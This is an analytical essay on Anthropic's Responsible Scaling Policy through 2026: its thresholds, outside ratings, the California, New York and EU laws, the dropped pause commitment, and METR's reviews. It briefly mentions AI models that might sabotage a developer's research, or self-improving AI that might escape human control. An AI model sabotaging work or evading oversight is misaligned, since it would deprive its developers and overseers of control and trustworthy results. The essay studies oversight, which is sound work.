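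Habryka and Greenblatt had called the blank row for ASL-4 in Anthropic's policy an IOU. By May 2025 Anthropic had filled in part of it, with one threshold for weapons (substantially helping a moderately resourced state programme) and one for research (dramatically speeding up AI progress). Its original promise also covered tests to warn that a model was approaching ASL-4, but the policy does not contain them. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards at the weapons threshold and planned to explain what they were "in a future update". At the research threshold, it wanted security good enough to stop a state from stealing the model's weights, but gave no detail on how.

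Anthropic had also changed the deadline for describing the remaining safeguards. In 2023 it had promised to work one level ahead. In version 2.2 it promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. This lets Anthropic write the rules for a dangerous model just before training or deploying it, when the pressure to write lenient rules is greatest.

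One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, since it had never concluded that Opus 4 was over the threshold. That seems too generous, because the promise was meant to have the next set of rules ready before they might be needed, and they might be needed as soon as a model might be over the threshold. Still, Anthropic did not breach the policy then in force. It had withdrawn the commitment through its official process, in which the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely found no explicit notice of the withdrawal in the main version history, only in a marked-up document linked from the same page. Joseph had said that outsiders should lose trust if Anthropic publicly changed the policy in a way that added risk, but they can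 do so only if they notice the change.

### How outsiders score the policies

SaferAI based its early grades, such as the 1.9, on everything a company had published, including research papers. It later rated only the safety frameworks, because these are standing commitments and because some companies publish more than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve companies first released that December, gives the fullest account of the later method.

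The ratings use 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Each criterion gets a score between 0% (no mention) and 100% (exemplary), and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

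Take the criterion on pausing. For full marks, a company must commit to halting development or release whenever it can't show that its safeguards are good enough, and explain how it would stop in time and how it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic got 50% under version 2.2, because it promised to pause the training of more capable models but used weaker language about releasing them. The criterion counts for 20% of its group, the group for 65% of risk analysis, and risk analysis for 25% of the total:

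0.50 × 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.016

The pause commitment therefore earned Anthropic 1.6 of its 34 points. If the company had deleted it, its total would have dropped to about 32.6%, just behind OpenAI. Anyone who considers the pause the most important part of the policy will find that penalty far too small.

A company can weaken a commitment and still get a perfect score. Anthropic got 100% for how often it tests its models, the only perfect score on that criterion, because it was the only company to set both a time limit and a computing limit. The year before, it had doubled the time limit from three months to six.

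| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | C |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | D |

The median of the twelve companies was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The low scores are partly due to the criteria, which SaferAI based on practices in industries such as nuclear power and aviation and describes as aspirational. The criteria also aren't neutral in this dispute, because Campos co-wrote the study and is the lead author of the risk management framework behind them. He argued in 2023 that companies should quantify risk, and they now lose marks if they don't. All twelve scored zero for stating a risk limit as a probability multiplied by a severity. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped to write the framework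 of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%.

Stelling and colleagues added up the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, using the usual weights, and got 54%. This number is more useful because it depends less on how other industries work. A company that copied all its rivals' best provisions would have scored three times the median.

The companies' best governance provisions combined score 75%, against a median of 20%. OpenAI has a board committee that can review decisions, G42 has a risk committee of senior managers and promises yearly outside audits, and chipmaker NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. None of these measures needs new science. Joseph's defence that nobody yet knows how to do these things is much stronger for risk analysis, where even the best provisions combined scored only 39%. But some of the best provisions come from companies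 that are not building the most capable models, and those companies may promise more because they are less likely to have to keep those promises.

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI loosened their language. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and found that the newer one replaced a threshold of roughly doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The newer version also let the company justify a release by its marginal risk relative to competitors. xAI changed many promises from "would" to "may" between its February 2025 draft and the final version in August, which also left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, which scored above those thresholds on hacking tests. xAI published no reason for removing the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether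 it did so because of Grok 4.

Other raters used different standards and got very different results. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, gave Anthropic 82% against a list of practices that the British government published in October 2023. The list described what careful AI companies were starting to do, and it included responsible capability scaling, so Anthropic did well because it had invented a scaling policy. The 82% is compatible with Anthropic's 34% because the company was ahead of what governments were asking of AI companies in 2023 but far behind what regulators ask of a nuclear plant.

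The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of independent experts grades companies in six areas. Besides the frameworks, these include current harms, information sharing and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, in the December 2025 edition, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. A newer edition came out in July 2026. Google DeepMind scored well above Meta in the December index but slightly below it in SaferAI's ratings. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. They say Meta's framework sets out threat scenarios in more detail, while the broader indexes also count safety research and reports on individual models.

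SaferAI's scores can't show whether a company keeps its promises or whether those promises are adequate. xAI, for example, committed to sharing test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and risks. A company could also set its thresholds so high that nothing would cross them and still get credit for having clear ones, while a careful company that writes little down would score badly. The ratings are most useful for judging whether an outsider could tell from the published text that a company had broken its promises. For most of the twelve companies rated, an outsider usually could not.

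### The laws that took up the policies

That became a legal question in 2025, when lawmakers began to rely on the same documents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and handles risks from models it uses internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

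The law lets each company set its own thresholds and safeguards. A developer may also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. This requirement would have addressed Lovely's complaint that changes were made quietly, but it would not have prevented the changes. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a commitment such as "we may consider pausing" is very hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still legally unclear.

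New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest close to California's law, including developers' freedom to revise their frameworks in public. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

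The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. One way to show compliance is to sign the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it. Signatories must send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and proceed with a model only if it stays within that level. They can revise their frameworks, but they must give the AI Office the new version and their reasons, and the revised framework must still meet the code's criteria. From August 2026 the Commission could fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, for breaking the Act. The code comes closest to what Campos wanted, although each company still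 proposes its own level of acceptable risk.

Joseph had hoped that lawmakers would learn from the companies' experiments. The American laws mostly adopted the format of the companies' policies, a published document with thresholds and safeguards, and left the content to the companies. In December 2025, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to cover its legal duties. It kept its wider promises in the RSP, which it calls its "voluntary framework". Stelling and colleagues continued to grade the RSP because they found it more comprehensive. If a court accepts Anthropic's division, California can fine the company for breaking the Frontier Compliance Framework, but Anthropic remains free to rewrite the RSP.

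## Version 3 in 2026 and its first tests

Anthropic used that freedom on 24 February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise in earlier versions to pause whenever it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new policy instead lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and, separately, the measures it thinks every leading developer would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the second list unilaterally.

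### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

In version 3, Anthropic broadly kept the promises it was already meeting and turned the harder ones into recommendations. For models that could help a novice make a known type of biological or chemical weapon, its own commitments barely differ from what it recommends to developers. It promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, and expects them to satisfy its recommendation. The two differ more for AI that can dramatically speed up research. Here Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models would not significantly help even a team backed by a leading state to cause a catastrophe, whether the team used the models or stole them. That would probably require security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, central records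 of all its critical AI development, regular checks on Claude's behaviour, and in-house testers who find more jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It doesn't guarantee that these measures will achieve the recommended level of safety.

It also dropped the plan to define ASL-4 and higher levels, and now uses "ASL" only for safeguards already in place.

The new Frontier Safety Roadmap contains public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic grades its own progress and says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. By 2 April it had met two fairly easy goals, launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. It replaced the first goal with more detailed targets.

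Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, state whether it has crossed any thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. It must admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its rivals' models are just as risky. This is closer to the risk assessment Campos wanted than anything in the earlier versions, but Anthropic still sets no risk threshold and doesn't have to give a probability.

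Anthropic must have outsiders review a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one past the threshold for automated AI research) and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete text and publish their opinion, but they can't block anything, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decisions.

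### When Anthropic would still hold back

An appendix on competitors contains the only remaining promises to delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
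| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay its own highly capable models until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Anything else | Nothing, though since version 3.1 Anthropic has said that it may pause anyway |

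The last row covers a close race in which at least one company is careless, the case people had argued about since 2023. The burden of proof has also shifted. Since version 2.0, doubt about a model had been enough to require stronger safeguards. Now Anthropic is obliged to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors' unreleased models and safety work, and it concedes that it will often lack this information. Under this appendix, Campos's "we don't know" mostly leaves Anthropic free to proceed.

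### The reasons for dropping the pause

Anthropic said the thresholds were much blurrier than it had expected. In biology, for example, it was still in Karnofsky's "grey zone", partly because laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out by the time the results arrived. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its uncertainty about whether models had crossed one weakened the case for action. Governments had also moved slowly, and politicians cared more about competitiveness.

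Its other reason was that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. It cited RAND's view that level 5 security, designed to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". This example proves less than it seems to, because Anthropic's own recommendations for the whole industry call for roughly level 4. Karnofsky argues more persuasively that security against states would have required a pause of perhaps several years. Anthropic deserves some credit for not defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply.

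Karnofsky, who expected people to be upset, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This fairly describes the footnote in version 2.0 but overstates the exception in version 1.0, which was much narrower. He concedes that people could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had given him that impression by telling him to hold the company to the policy as an explicit commitment. Joseph had said publicly in 2024 that if the security wasn't ready, "we should pause".

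I think critics who say Anthropic broke a promise are therefore mostly right about what people were led to expect, though Anthropic did follow its written procedure for changing the policy. Whether the change was wise is a separate question that depends largely on the argument from marginal risk.

### If every company argued this way

Anthropic argues that if it paused while careless developers went ahead, they would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Suppose four companies can each build a dangerous model, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if one of them does, 11% if two do, 12% if three do and 13% if all four do. Once all four are building, each can truthfully say that dropping out would reduce the risk by only one percentage point. Those reductions add up to only 4 of the 13 points, and no company counts the other 9 as its own, even though the risk would be zero if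 all four stopped.

Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, and the policy in the second row of the table is a partial remedy. It resembles Campos's 2023 proposal that each company promise to follow strict rules if its large competitors did too. But he also wanted reliable enforcement, without which the promise is weak. If all four companies adopted the policy in that row, each could wait for evidence about the other three, and none would have to go first.

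The argument also assumes that a company's choices have little effect on its rivals. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that other companies copy Anthropic's good practices because they compete for the same recruits and customers, and that this effect is very strong. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If he is right, Anthropic's marginal risk includes the risk from whatever its rivals do because of its example, and a company with that much influence has less excuse to treat their behaviour as fixed.

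Version 3.0 makes it harder to use the argument quietly. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe its efforts to get governments to act, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The Trust may be a weaker check than it sounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

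### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Version 3.2, in April, let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold required a model to give significant help towards a disaster far worse than COVID-19. The new one covers disasters about as bad as COVID-19 but apparently requires a more capable model, which must be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists a weapons project would otherwise need.

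Anthropic rewrote the threshold for automated AI research twice. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified this, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, provided that AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

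As in version 2.0, doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so a normal 9-fold yearly gain would become 81-fold. The doubling is relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

Suppose progress used to be 9-fold a year, would have slowed to 3-fold by now, and stays at 9-fold only because of AI. AI has doubled the rate, since a 9-fold gain is two successive 3-fold gains (3 × 3 = 9). But under the second comparison Anthropic has not crossed the threshold, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic made this explicit in version 3.4, reasoning that the trend might continue if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up. That is sensible for a threshold intended to catch runaway progress, but it also means that AI could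 be doing a huge share of the research without triggering the threshold.

The August Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after this change. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded the acceleration was below a factor of 2. METR, which saw the private version, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that they had not. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the conclusion depended heavily on who made the judgement.

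### Met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus had to describe the risks. On 2 November it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it stated in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had. According to Zinner, Anthropic explained that it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had seen in the current ones. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

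Both statements can be true. The card is about one model, which Anthropic did not think was close to replacing its research staff. The prospectus is about the pace of the whole company's work, and under version 3.4 an expected doubling is enough. That wording makes sense because by the time a new model's test scores show that progress has sped up, the faster research has already happened. Anthropic admitted in the same filings that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards.

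On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on its investigation, judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the Associated Press summarised METR's finding as development about twice as fast as a year earlier. The policy's test instead uses a longer baseline and takes into account what caused the increase. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts, because METR had to leave them out of its public report.

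Meeting the threshold required Anthropic to do surprisingly little. The next Risk Report, due by February 2027, needs a full outside review if it covers a highly capable model and is heavily redacted. That requirement might not apply yet, since a finding about future models may not make any existing model "highly capable". The first promise to delay covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", but only if Anthropic also has a clear lead, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor near the threshold has contained its risks. Amodei was calling for new laws that same month, so he presumably didn't think they had.

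Under version 2.2, a model that crossed the research threshold would have needed security able to stop a state from stealing it. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to change the policy or pause, which is nearly the choice Wiblin had put to Joseph. Anthropic changed the policy less than nine months before it would have faced that choice.

Karnofsky's argument has some support here, however. He had felt pressure to find models below the thresholds because a pause would be so disruptive. Once crossing a threshold had almost no consequences for Anthropic, the company declared one met based on expectations alone, though it could easily have called the data unclear. Securities law may be part of the reason, since investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

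### The protest and the pause

Anthropic's shares went on sale on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had led the release of the MisAnthropic Statement, which now has over 1,000 signatories. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first" (quoted in Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026).

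Two founders of the Future of Life Institute signed it, and in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute also accused Anthropic of abandoning its promise to pause and of removing key tripwires for self-improvement. The first charge is correct, and the second is partly correct. Version 3.0 has no equivalent of the old threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job, but Anthropic had mainly worried that such a model might sabotage its work, and it now has a separate threshold for sabotage. The institute also quoted Hubinger, who had defended the policy in 2023 and now leads Anthropic's alignment work. He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Campos had asked for this kind of number, which Anthropic's policy still doesn't contain.

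Amodei published his essay on 30 November. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and Anthropic wanted better security for the weights and better alignment before starting it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause on the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said the delay could last longer if he was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

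Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but Anthropic can still use the unreleased models to speed up its own research, which is the danger the November threshold addresses. Delaying pretraining slows that process directly. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from making models more capable to working on safety.

Anthropic's leaders chose to do this, though the policy did not require it. Neither promise to delay applied, and Amodei describes the decision as proactive and says no safety incident caused it. Anthropic also seems to have held back an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for reasons outside the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary, attributes that decision to a separate judgement about hacking, which has no threshold of its own in version 3.

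The delay is still evidence for Anthropic's defenders. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unilaterally, but it then did, at least briefly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose on the news. But the people who set the higher standard will also decide when Anthropic has met it. And if a company can delay a release for six weeks on its own in a close race, it could probably have kept a promise to pause for short periods, even if it could not have paused for several years.

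### Outside evaluators

Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI self-improvement. He also proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators earlier in the autumn and has begun working with some. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends much the same for other developers.

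METR's recent work shows why the terms of access matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The evaluators saw far more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. In a full review under version 3.4, Anthropic may keep confidential information out of the published text but may not otherwise restrict what reviewers publish, so a veto like the one it held over Jurkovic and colleagues would break its own rules.
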